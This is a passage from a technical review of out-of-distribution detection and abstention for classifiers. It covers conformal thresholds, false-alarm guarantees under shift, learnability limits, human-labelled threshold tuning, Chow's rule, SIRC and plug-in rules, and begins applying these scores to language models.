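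The explanation fits these rankings, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two networks differ in architecture and pre-training as well as collapse, and nobody varied collapse alone. The paper's claim that class-average scores are nearly optimal under collapse is also too strong. Collapse describes where the training classes lie but doesn't determine where an unfamiliar image, such as the fox in profile, will land.

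Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned activations matter more than the sophistication of the score. However, in the variance analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, which covers a single architecture, the network alone explained 10% of the variation and its pairing with the detector explained 21%, which suggests that the pairing matters more than the network alone. GradNorm, for example, was among the weaker detectors on the ResNet-50 networks but one of the two best on the fine-tuned transformer.

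## A threshold set on familiar data alone

A system needs a threshold to decide when to abstain, whatever network and score it uses. Examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet are usually unavailable, but held-out familiar inputs are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms.

### Counting up from the lowest familiar score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or choosing the score. These form the calibration set.
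2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate α, and round α(n + 1) down to a whole number k.
4. Reject a new input if its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score.

With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, α(n + 1) is 50.05, so k = 50. The score of a new familiar input can land in any of 1,001 places in the sorted list. If all places are equally likely, it falls below the 50th smallest score with probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Ties between scores can only lower this probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so it applies to the MSP, the energy score or any other score. A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration inputs, because with 18 or fewer, k is zero and the detector rejects nothing.

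The places are equally likely only if the calibration inputs and the new familiar input are exchangeable. This means that if someone shuffled all 1,001 inputs, nobody could tell from the inputs which one arrived last. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

Training images are usually unsuitable for setting the threshold, because the network has already adapted to them. Balachandran (2026) set thresholds for a nearest-neighbor score with a 10% limit on false alarms in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Thresholds from training data gave 19.4% false alarms on average, compared with 10.0% for thresholds from held-out test data. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between training and test data, and says that a deployed system has only training data. But the tests include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose training and test photographs come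 from the same collections. For these, the network's closer fit to its training images is a likelier cause. A team can avoid that problem by setting some images aside before training and using them to choose the threshold.

### How much one calibration set can mislead

The 5% limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets. A team has only one, so its threshold may be somewhat too high or too low. For independent inputs without tied scores, the long-run false-alarm rate of a threshold set on one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The table shows what this implies for α = 5%.

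| Calibration inputs | k | False-alarm rate for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on about 530,000 spare images of house numbers from SVHN. They made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

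Almost half of all calibration sets of 1,000 inputs give a long-run rate above 5%. A team that needs more certainty can set the threshold at the 39th smallest score instead of the 50th, which keeps the long-run rate at or below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets. The average rate then drops to 3.9%, and the detector catches fewer unfamiliar inputs.

### The same rule as a p-value

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*, express the rule through a number for each input:

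p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach a guaranteed error rate to the output of any model. Rejecting x when p(x) ≤ α is the same as rejecting it when its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score. If 12 of the 1,000 calibration scores are at or below the new input's score, the p-value is 13/1,001, or 1.3%, so the detector rejects the input at a 5% limit but accepts it at a 1% limit.

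A p-value of 1.3% means that at most 1.3% of familiar inputs would get a p-value this low, not that the input has a 1.3% chance of being familiar. Converting to p-values puts the MSP and the energy score on a common scale. Except for new ties, it keeps the inputs in the same order, so it can't make a poor score rank them better.

Novello and colleagues also apply the idea to benchmark results. A test set is a finite sample, so the false-alarm rates used to compute an AUROC may be too low by chance. They replace each rate with an upper bound, so that all the bounds hold together with 99% confidence. The table shows the effect on three scores for near-OOD images, using a ResNet-18.

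| Score | CIFAR-10, usual AUROC | CIFAR-10, corrected | ImageNet-200, usual AUROC | ImageNet-200, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7% | 86.6% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Energy | 86.9% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Maximum logit | 86.9% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The correction worsens each score's result by 1.0 to 1.5 points. A one-point difference between scores can still be meaningful, because scores tested on the same images share much of their sampling error. The correction covers only the familiar images, so it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the unfamiliar ones and the larger uncertainty about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

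Out-of-distribution scores can also be used in conformal prediction, which can give a classifier a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A better score makes the lists shorter. On CIFAR-10 with an error limit of 0.5%, Novello and colleagues got lists averaging 1.85 labels with a version of the Mahalanobis score, 2.44 with softmax and 7.15 with ODIN. At a 5% limit, Mahalanobis and softmax were practically equal.

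### The share of unfamiliar inputs caught

The guarantee covers only familiar inputs. Random scores would satisfy it, rejecting 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones. A score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, as the energy score did for most of the cancer survival models, would also satisfy it but reject fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar ones.

Even a useful detector may help little when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are unfamiliar. A detector that rejects 5% of familiar inputs and catches 35% of unfamiliar ones would reject 495 familiar inputs and only 35 unfamiliar ones.

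| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,405 | 65 | 9,470 |
| Rejected | 495 | 35 | 530 |

The detector catches 35 unfamiliar inputs and misses 65, and it raises 495 false alarms, or about 14 for each catch. The unfamiliar share falls from 1% of all inputs to 0.69% of accepted inputs (65/9,470), and someone has to review the 530 flagged inputs.

A catch rate of 35% isn't unusually poor. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 81% if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Even a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs would raise 495 false alarms at this threshold, so 83% of the inputs it rejected would be familiar.

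Bates and colleagues instead show how to keep the expected share of false alarms among rejections at or below a chosen level q. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, to their p-values. Given m inputs, the procedure finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most qj/m, then rejects the j inputs with the smallest p-values.

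This limit is hard to meet when unfamiliar inputs are rare. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which an input gets only by scoring below the entire calibration set. For the stream of 10,000 inputs and q = 10%, the procedure can reject anything only if at least 100 inputs score that low. About ten familiar inputs will score that low by chance, so about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs would have to as well. A larger calibration set allows smaller p-values, which makes it possible to reject a few extreme inputs on their own.

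### What familiar data cannot teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether a better learning method that trains only on familiar examples could also guarantee catching unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the method's average loss approaches the lowest that any rule available to it could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, and for any proportion of unfamiliar inputs.

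"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection isn't learnable if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is allowed, except in trivial cases. One obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and the detector can't tell the two groups apart within it. In a stream of 10,000 inputs with 1% unfamiliar, 990 familiar inputs and 50 unfamiliar ones are of this kind, so accepting them all causes fewer errors than rejecting them. If half the stream is unfamiliar, the counts are 500 and 2,500, so rejecting them is better. The familiar training data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two rules.

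Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two distributions never overlap, if the method chooses from a restricted family of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this result to methods that can use any rule, even when the number of examples needed has no fixed limit. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and nothing in it shows whether a gap contains familiar inputs that haven't appeared yet or unfamiliar ones.

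Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the number of examples needed has a fixed upper limit if that region is also bounded in size.

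The logit scores don't measure this distance, so the result doesn't give them a guarantee. The assumption can also fail in the network's own features. The fox in profile has the same activations as a typical dog, so its distance from the familiar data is zero.

These theorems concern whole families of distributions, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular dataset. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar images differ clearly in both class and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Removing the threshold doesn't avoid the problem. In an extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank images.

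### When the familiar inputs change

The false-alarm guarantee fails if familiar inputs stop resembling the calibration set, because their scores shift while the threshold stays fixed. If familiar scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 6.71 rejects 5% of them.

| Familiar scores after the change | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Average 9, standard deviation 2 | 12.6% |
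| Average 8, standard deviation 2 | 25.9% |
| Average 10, standard deviation 3 | 13.6% |
| Average 11, standard deviation 2 | 1.6% |

The full-spectrum tests suggest that covariate shift often lowers the scores of known classes, so the shift will usually cause too many false alarms. In the stream example, a false-alarm rate of 25.9% would mean 2,564 false alarms instead of 495.

The false-alarm rate can rise when the mix of familiar inputs changes, even if no individual image does. The 5% limit is an average over all familiar inputs, so a detector could reject every pug and still meet it. If pugs are 2% of familiar inputs, a detector that rejects all of them and 3.1% of the others has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If pugs then become 10% of familiar inputs, the rate rises to 12.8%.

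*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on designing molecules and other objects with generative models, points to versions of the conformal p-value that allow for covariate shift. The usual approach weights each calibration input by how common inputs like it are now, divided by how common they were before. In the pug example, each pug would get a weight of 5 (10% divided by 2%) and every other input a weight of 0.92. The team has to know or estimate these ratios, and weighting can't account for drawings if the calibration set contains only photographs.

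Not every shift causes harm. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) reports simulations of a related method that limits the share of false alarms among rejections. Shifting the mean of the background variable or increasing its variance did not raise that share, but halving the variance tended to push it slightly above the limit. These simulations used a bell-shaped background variable and a score that accounts for it, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers.

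*CARE* (2026) tested whether thresholds transfer between datasets, using a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, with a 15% limit on errors. The thresholds stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers, and the exception reached 15.5%. They were cautious, with error rates well below 15% on their original data, so errors could rise on new data without exceeding the limit. The paper still recommends recalibrating for each new setting, because the formal guarantee doesn't carry over. The results are encouraging for cautious thresholds in general, but the study didn't test whether thresholds on logit scores transfer.

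### Recalibrating without labels

A deployed system receives many new inputs, but usually without labels showing which are familiar. Balachandran proposes setting the threshold from this mixed stream. If at most 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the detector can reject the lowest-scoring 4.95% of a recent window, or 495 of 10,000 inputs. Even if all 495 were familiar, they would be at most 5% of the familiar inputs in the window, which number at least 9,900.

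The method subtracts a safety margin because a window is a finite sample. For 10,000 inputs and 97.5% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the detector would reject only about 3.6% of the window. The upper limit on the unfamiliar share can be a policy decision or an estimate from the stream. Balachandran's experiments used an estimate, which is reliable only under a further assumption that nobody can verify without labels.

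The experiments covered 96 combinations of network and data, including images, text and documents. In the cases where thresholds set on training data clearly gave too many false alarms, the new method's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a limit of 10%. At the median, it caught 67% as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set on held-out familiar data from the test distribution. Some of that loss occurs because the method's threshold is stricter than the limit requires, with an average false-alarm rate less than half the limit. All the results are for the nearest-neighbor score, and no other researcher has published a replication.

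Balachandran also proves that some loss is unavoidable. Imagine two streams of 10,000 inputs with identical scores, in which 595 inputs fall in the range that used to hold the lowest 5% of familiar scores. In stream A, all the inputs are familiar and some scores have drifted downwards. In stream B, 495 of the 595 are familiar and the other 100 are unfamiliar inputs that score just like them. A 5% limit allows at most 500 rejections in stream A. Without labels, a detector can't tell the streams apart, so it must use the same threshold in stream B, where it catches about 500/595 = 84% of the unfamiliar inputs. For an unfamiliar share π, the general limit is

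α / [π + α(1 − π)]

This limit matters most for an otherwise excellent detector. If a detector catches only 35% of unfamiliar inputs, the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar scores hurts its performance far more than this limit does.

Some detectors use their own decisions to update the examples they use to recognize unfamiliar inputs, which can make them much worse. One type compares new inputs with a stored collection of those that looked most unfamiliar. When a batch contains only familiar inputs, the detector still adds the oddest ones. Similar familiar inputs then look more unfamiliar, so it adds those too. Balachandran tested this on streams in which unfamiliar inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total. Familiar inputs came to make up more than 90% of the collection, and the AUROC fell by an average of 16 points. It fell by 11 points in a repeat with new random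 seeds. Judging each addition against a fixed set of familiar inputs prevented the collapse, but updating the collection then didn't improve detection.

### Adjusting the threshold with human labels

Labels from people make it possible to limit missed unfamiliar inputs directly. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, aim to keep the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts below 5%. (They call this share the false positive rate, a term that Novello and colleagues and Balachandran use for false alarms.) Their method works with any score:

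1. Start with the highest possible threshold, so that an expert sees every input.
2. Once the threshold comes down, send all rejected inputs to the expert, along with a random sample of the accepted ones.
3. Use the labels to estimate what share of unfamiliar inputs would pass each possible threshold. In the experiments, the random sample was 20%, so each unfamiliar input found in it counts five times.
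4. Add a margin for uncertainty, and choose the lowest threshold at which the result is still at most 5%.

The margin shrinks as the expert finds more unfamiliar inputs, so the method is slow when such inputs are rare. The table shows how many inputs arrived in a simulation before the method found a threshold below the maximum. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Unfamiliar share | Inputs before a usable threshold | Unfamiliar inputs among them |
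|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The method needed about 354 unfamiliar examples in every case. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, finding that many would take about 35,000 inputs, and the expert would have to label them all.

The labels can't improve the score either. In the stream example with equal bell curves, a threshold that accepts only 5% of unfamiliar inputs would reject about 65% of familiar ones, or more than 6,400 of the 9,900. The method guarantees few misses, but the expert may have to handle most of the inputs.

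Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their limit holds at all times once the method has enough labels, as long as the distributions don't change. Their experiments used a smaller margin, with constants chosen by simulation, because the margin used in the proof can be too large in practice. The successful results therefore support the version with the smaller margin but don't test the proven guarantee.

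This method has the opposite weakness to a quantile threshold. A change in the unfamiliar inputs affects the share of them that is accepted, whereas a change in the familiar inputs alone doesn't, although it may send more cases to the expert. In one test on a CIFAR-10 network, the unfamiliar images were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, then CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and scenes. After the switch, labels from before it made the threshold look safer than it was.

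To adapt faster, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only a window of the most recent unfamiliar examples. With a short window, the method detects a change sooner, but the margin stays wide and the threshold stays higher than necessary. They also tried restarting after each detected change, which discards the old labels and sends every input to the expert again. In a simulation, the method detected the change early with a window of 5,000 examples but never reached the best threshold, while a window of 10,000 was a reasonable compromise.

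*ASAT* (2025) uses expert labels to update both the score and the threshold, which could reduce false alarms that are unavoidable with a fixed score. It reports accepting more familiar inputs than the methods it was compared with, while keeping the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts within its limit. Its guarantee also requires stable distributions, and the paper leaves covariate shift and mistaken expert labels for later work.

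## Abstaining on errors and on unfamiliar inputs with one score

A system abstains to avoid the harm of wrong answers. It can be wrong because it mistakes one known class for another or because it has never learned the input's class. A threshold set at a quantile of the scores on familiar data does not account for how harmful either mistake is.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the predicted label has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, which means

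answer if p ≥ 1 − c

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. Chow, who published on character recognition in 1957. If abstaining has a loss of c = 0.2 and an error has a loss of 1, the system should answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right. At p = 0.75, answering has an expected loss of 0.25, so the system should abstain.

The rule requires the actual probability that the prediction is correct. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so the bicycle (B) has an MSP of 0.982 even though its prediction has no chance of being correct.

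An energy score of 10 or a maximum logit of 9 is not a probability, so comparing it with 0.8 makes no sense. Using such a score in Chow's rule requires calibrating it on labeled inputs. Platt scaling does this by fitting two numbers, u and v, so that 1/(1 + exp(−(uS + v))) matches the share of correct answers at each score S. The table uses invented values of u = 0.8 and v = −5, with c = 0.2.

| Input | Chance of being right | MSP | Calibrated energy score |
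|---|---|---|---|
| A, the clear dog | about 0.98 | 0.982, answer | 0.953, answer |
| B, the bicycle | 0 | 0.982, answer | 0.272, abstain |
| C, the dog or cat | 0.5 | 0.500, abstain | 0.940, answer |

Each score makes one mistake. Calibration can't correct the energy score's mistake on C because it assigns nearly the same probability to inputs with nearly the same energy, and most inputs that score as high as C may well be clear.

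Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every input a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A team that only wants to limit errors to 5% of the answers the classifier gives can choose a threshold on labeled held-out data without calibrating the scores, as long as the input distribution doesn't change.

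### Risk and coverage

Selective classification measures the trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose four predictions, from the highest score to the lowest, are right, right, wrong and right. Answering only the top two gives 50% coverage and 0% risk, while answering all four gives 100% coverage and 25% risk.

| Answers given | Coverage | Risk |
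|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% |

The average risk is 14.6%. Ranking the wrong prediction last would lower the average to 6.25%, and correcting that prediction would lower it to zero. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is this average taken over the whole curve, so lower is better.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because it measures both how accurate the classifier is and how well the score detects its errors. AUROC for separating right from wrong answers measures only the second, so a training method can improve it by adding errors that are easy to detect. In the paper's tests on the CIFAR datasets, a method called ConfidNet had a better AUROC than softmax confidence averaged over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. But averaging also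 made the classifier more accurate, and it gave a better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3% on CIFAR-100.

### Softmax confidence against newer scores

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue images and house numbers. They compared 12 scores on small convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. They tested the scores on images from the training distribution, corrupted copies, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. In the new-class tests, they left out misclassified familiar images so that the result would depend on how well the score detected new classes.

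The table gives some of the AURCs for the transformer. BREEDS groups ImageNet images into 13 broad categories.

| Training data | Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Same distribution | 8.6% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| BREEDS | New varieties of known classes | 10.5% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same distribution | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
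| CIFAR-100 | With CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | With SVHN as new classes | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| SVHN | With held-out digits as new classes | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The MSP, either plain or averaged over thinned networks, was best or close to best except on new classes, where the other scores often did better, though usually only slightly. The high AURCs for new classes are partly due to the mix of images. In the CIFAR-100 test with SVHN, 76% of the images are unfamiliar, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 42%.

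No score beat the softmax baseline across the full range of tests. But the study included only two of the newer detection scores, leaving out the energy score and all methods that edit activations. The Mahalanobis networks were also fine-tuned with different settings, so differences between classifiers may partly explain why that score did worse.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish values extremely close to 1. With two classes, logit leads of 18 and 25 both round to an MSP of exactly 1, so the score can't rank one above the other. On the CIFAR-10 transformer, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 85.9% with 32 bits and 94.9% with 64. Dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax also reduces the problem. Published comparisons on transformers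 may therefore understate the MSP's performance unless the researchers used 64 bits or a temperature.

### Better at new classes, worse at errors

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, with an error rate of 19%. They measured the two kinds of failure separately by comparing correctly classified images from these classes first with misclassified ones and then with images from nine unfamiliar datasets.

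| Correct answers against | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Unfamiliar images, average | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Similar new classes only | 85.6% | 82.0% |

The energy score is one point better at detecting unfamiliar images but eight points worse at detecting errors. Xia and Bouganis explain that a standard detection test counts a misclassified image of a dog as familiar, so a score can do better on that test by rating such images higher. But avoiding wrong answers requires rating them lower.

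Which score is better overall depends on the mix of inputs. If errors make up a share w of everything the system should reject, the AUROC for correct answers against all of it is

w · AUROC(errors) + (1 − w) · AUROC(unfamiliar)

With these figures, the energy score does better than the MSP only if w is below about 11%. At an error rate of 19%, that requires about three unfamiliar inputs for every two familiar ones. The energy score needs a smaller share of unfamiliar inputs to do better at a strict threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of correct answers, the energy score accepts 35% of unfamiliar images and 70% of errors, while the MSP accepts 43% and 52%. The energy score then accepts fewer bad inputs in total once about 30% of all inputs are unfamiliar. Both calculations treat accepting an error and accepting an unfamiliar input as equally bad.

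The 2026 comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar division on convolutional networks.

### SIRC: a second score that matters only when it is unusual

Xia and Bouganis propose keeping the MSP and adding a second score that responds to unfamiliar inputs. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), computes

S(x) = −(1 − MSP) · [1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))]

S₂ can be the sum of the absolute values of the activations, or a residual score that is lower when more of the activation vector lies outside the directions in which familiar activations mainly vary. The parameter a is the average of S₂ on familiar data minus three standard deviations, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation.

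For an input with an average S₂, the bracket is 1 + exp(−3) = 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical inputs almost exactly as the MSP does. The bracket rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the average and to 8.4 at five. If the dog A has an average S₂ and the bicycle B has one five standard deviations below average, their scores are −0.019 and −0.154, so they are no longer tied.

Setting a and b requires no labels or unfamiliar data, but SIRC assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a low S₂. If they don't, the bracket stays near 1 and the score falls back to the MSP. The table shows the share of images the ResNet-50 networks accept when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified familiar images.

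| Images that should be rejected | MSP | Energy | Residual alone | SIRC, MSP with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | 52.1% | 69.8% | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| Similar new classes | 59.7% | 68.7% | 96.8% | 60.0% |
| Colonoscopy frames | 26.5% | 14.2% | 99.6% | 27.3% |
| Random noise | 56.8% | 29.1% | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| Average of nine unfamiliar sets | 43.3% | 35.3% | 79.0% | 35.0% |

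SIRC matches the energy score's average on unfamiliar images without accepting more errors. The residual is useless on colonoscopy frames, but adding it lowers performance by less than one point. SIRC does not help with new classes that resemble the training classes, where the residual also carries no useful information. It also can't reject an input with an MSP of exactly 1, however unusual its activations are, because the first factor in the formula is then zero.

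### The optimal rule and what it requires

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule with the lowest expected cost. They assign a cost of c_in to abstaining on a familiar input, c_out to answering an unfamiliar one, and 1 − c_in − c_out to a wrong answer on a familiar one. Let p(x) be the true probability of the most likely known class, and let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best rule is to abstain if

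(1 − c_in − c_out) · [1 − p(x)] + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

The left side is the expected loss from answering and the right side is the loss from abstaining, both relative to the density of familiar inputs. If c_out is zero, the inequality reduces to Chow's rule with c = c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to 1, errors on familiar inputs have zero loss, and only the density ratio matters.

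This example uses c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.4, so a wrong answer on a familiar input has a penalty of 0.5. The density ratios below are invented.

| Input | p(x) | P_out/P_in | Cost of answering | Decision at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the clear dog | 0.982 | 0.01 | 0.013 | Answer |
| B, the bicycle | 0.982 | 2 | 0.809 | Abstain |
| C, the dog or cat | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.254 | Abstain |

One rule now handles all three inputs correctly. In effect, its confidence threshold rises with the input's density ratio. When the ratio is zero, the system answers if p(x) is at least 0.8. At a ratio of 0.2, the threshold is 0.96, and above 0.25 the system abstains even if p(x) is 1.

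In practice the density ratio is unknown, and the costs must also reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are. If c_out = 0.4 was right when half of all inputs were unfamiliar, it should be 99 times smaller relative to the other costs when only 1% are. Answering B would then have an expected cost of about 0.017, and the optimal rule would be to answer.

Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways to approximate the rule. The first needs only familiar data and puts an existing detection score in place of P_in/P_out. Ranking inputs well is not enough here, because doubling the score halves its term in the inequality and changes the decisions. The second trains the network on an additional unlabeled "wild" collection that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It also needs some inputs that are certainly familiar, from which it estimates the familiar share π of the collection. If an input is R times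 as common in the wild collection as in the familiar data, then

P_out/P_in = (R − π)/(1 − π)

For π = 0.9 and R = 1.1, this gives 0.2/0.1 = 2.

The next table gives results for the first approach on an ImageNet network, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. The metric is the area under a risk–coverage curve in which accepting an unfamiliar image counts three times as much as a wrong answer on a familiar one, so lower is better. ImageNet-O contains images selected to mislead a ResNet.

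| Unfamiliar images | MSP | SIRC, residual | Plug-in rule, residual | Plug-in rule, activation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

With the residual as the second score, the plug-in rule beat SIRC on five of eight unfamiliar datasets and did worse than the MSP on the other three. With activation size, it did worse than the MSP on all eight. The formula is optimal only for the true density ratio, and a poor substitute can make it worse than making no adjustment for unfamiliar inputs. SIRC's product can't reproduce the optimal sum, but it limits the damage from a weak second score.

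The wild collection helped most when it resembled the test inputs. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, 10% of the collection came from the same unfamiliar dataset used in the test, and the second approach had the best result on five of seven datasets. When the collection contained other kinds of unfamiliar images, the versions that used only familiar data often did better.

### What a detector should reject

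These methods all assume that a system should reject its own errors as well as inputs from new classes, whereas most detection benchmarks assume it should reject only inputs from new classes. The two targets differ only on inputs from known classes that the system misclassifies.

| Input to a cat-or-dog classifier | Reject new classes | Reject errors |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a dog, labeled "dog" | Accept | Accept |
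| Drawing of a dog, labeled "cat" | Accept | Reject |
| Fox, labeled "dog" | Reject | Reject |

Any label a classifier gives an image from a new class is wrong, so the disagreement is only about misclassified images of known classes. It matters little for a classifier with a 1% error rate, but a great deal for one with a 19% error rate or for an accurate classifier that must handle blurred or drawn images.

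*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the second target in terms of a model's scope, the set of inputs it gets right. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside that scope. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes and so need different monitors. The strongest reason for this target is that abstention is usually meant to stop wrong answers from reaching a user. It also removes the need to decide how blurred a photo of a dog must be before it counts as unfamiliar. Jaeger and colleagues argue that such decisions are highly subjective, and that standard tests reward detectors for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

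The best reason to reject only new classes is that an unfamiliar input may need a different response from a familiar one that is hard to classify. Krumpl and colleagues give the example of a food-sorting line that encounters foreign material, possibly an allergen. An operator may need to stop the line for foreign material, but an apple that could be either of two varieties needs only a second look. If a single score is low in both cases, the operator can't use it to distinguish them. Krumpl and colleagues therefore want a detector to accept misclassified familiar images as readily as correctly classified ones, so that its score reflects a change in the inputs and not the difficulty of classifying them.

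If every rejected input gets the same treatment, such as review by the same person, the error target is the better choice, and a detector should have to beat the MSP on risk and coverage. If errors and unfamiliar inputs get different treatment, the system needs two scores with separate thresholds. Researchers can report both kinds of result. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), for example, reports AURC alongside the AUROC on unfamiliar data.

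## The same scores in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score can therefore be computed at every step.

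Different tokens can lead to the same answer, whereas labels like "dog" and "cat" rule each other out. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. If a model gives each wording a probability of 0.4, its top probability is 0.4, even though the answer's total probability is 0.8. Text classifiers avoid this problem because they choose from a short list of labels.

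For a language model, "unfamiliar" can mean a topic or request outside the training data, a question that the supplied text doesn't answer, or a fact the model never learned. An image classifier always mislabels an image from a new class, but a language model may well answer a question on a new topic correctly.

### New requests and new topics for text classifiers

*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant by purpose, or "intent". For the ROSTD test, people wrote roughly 4,590 requests that matched none of the 12 known intents, such as "fix a pot of coffee" for an assistant that handles alarms and weather. The other test held out some of the seven intents in SNIPS, an existing dataset. The table shows average AUROCs.

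| Score | ROSTD, newly written requests | SNIPS, held-out intents |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| MSP at T = 1000 | 76.9% | 94.3% |
| Distance from equal probabilities | 76.9% | 94.5% |
| Distance from training frequencies | 95.8% | 94.5% |

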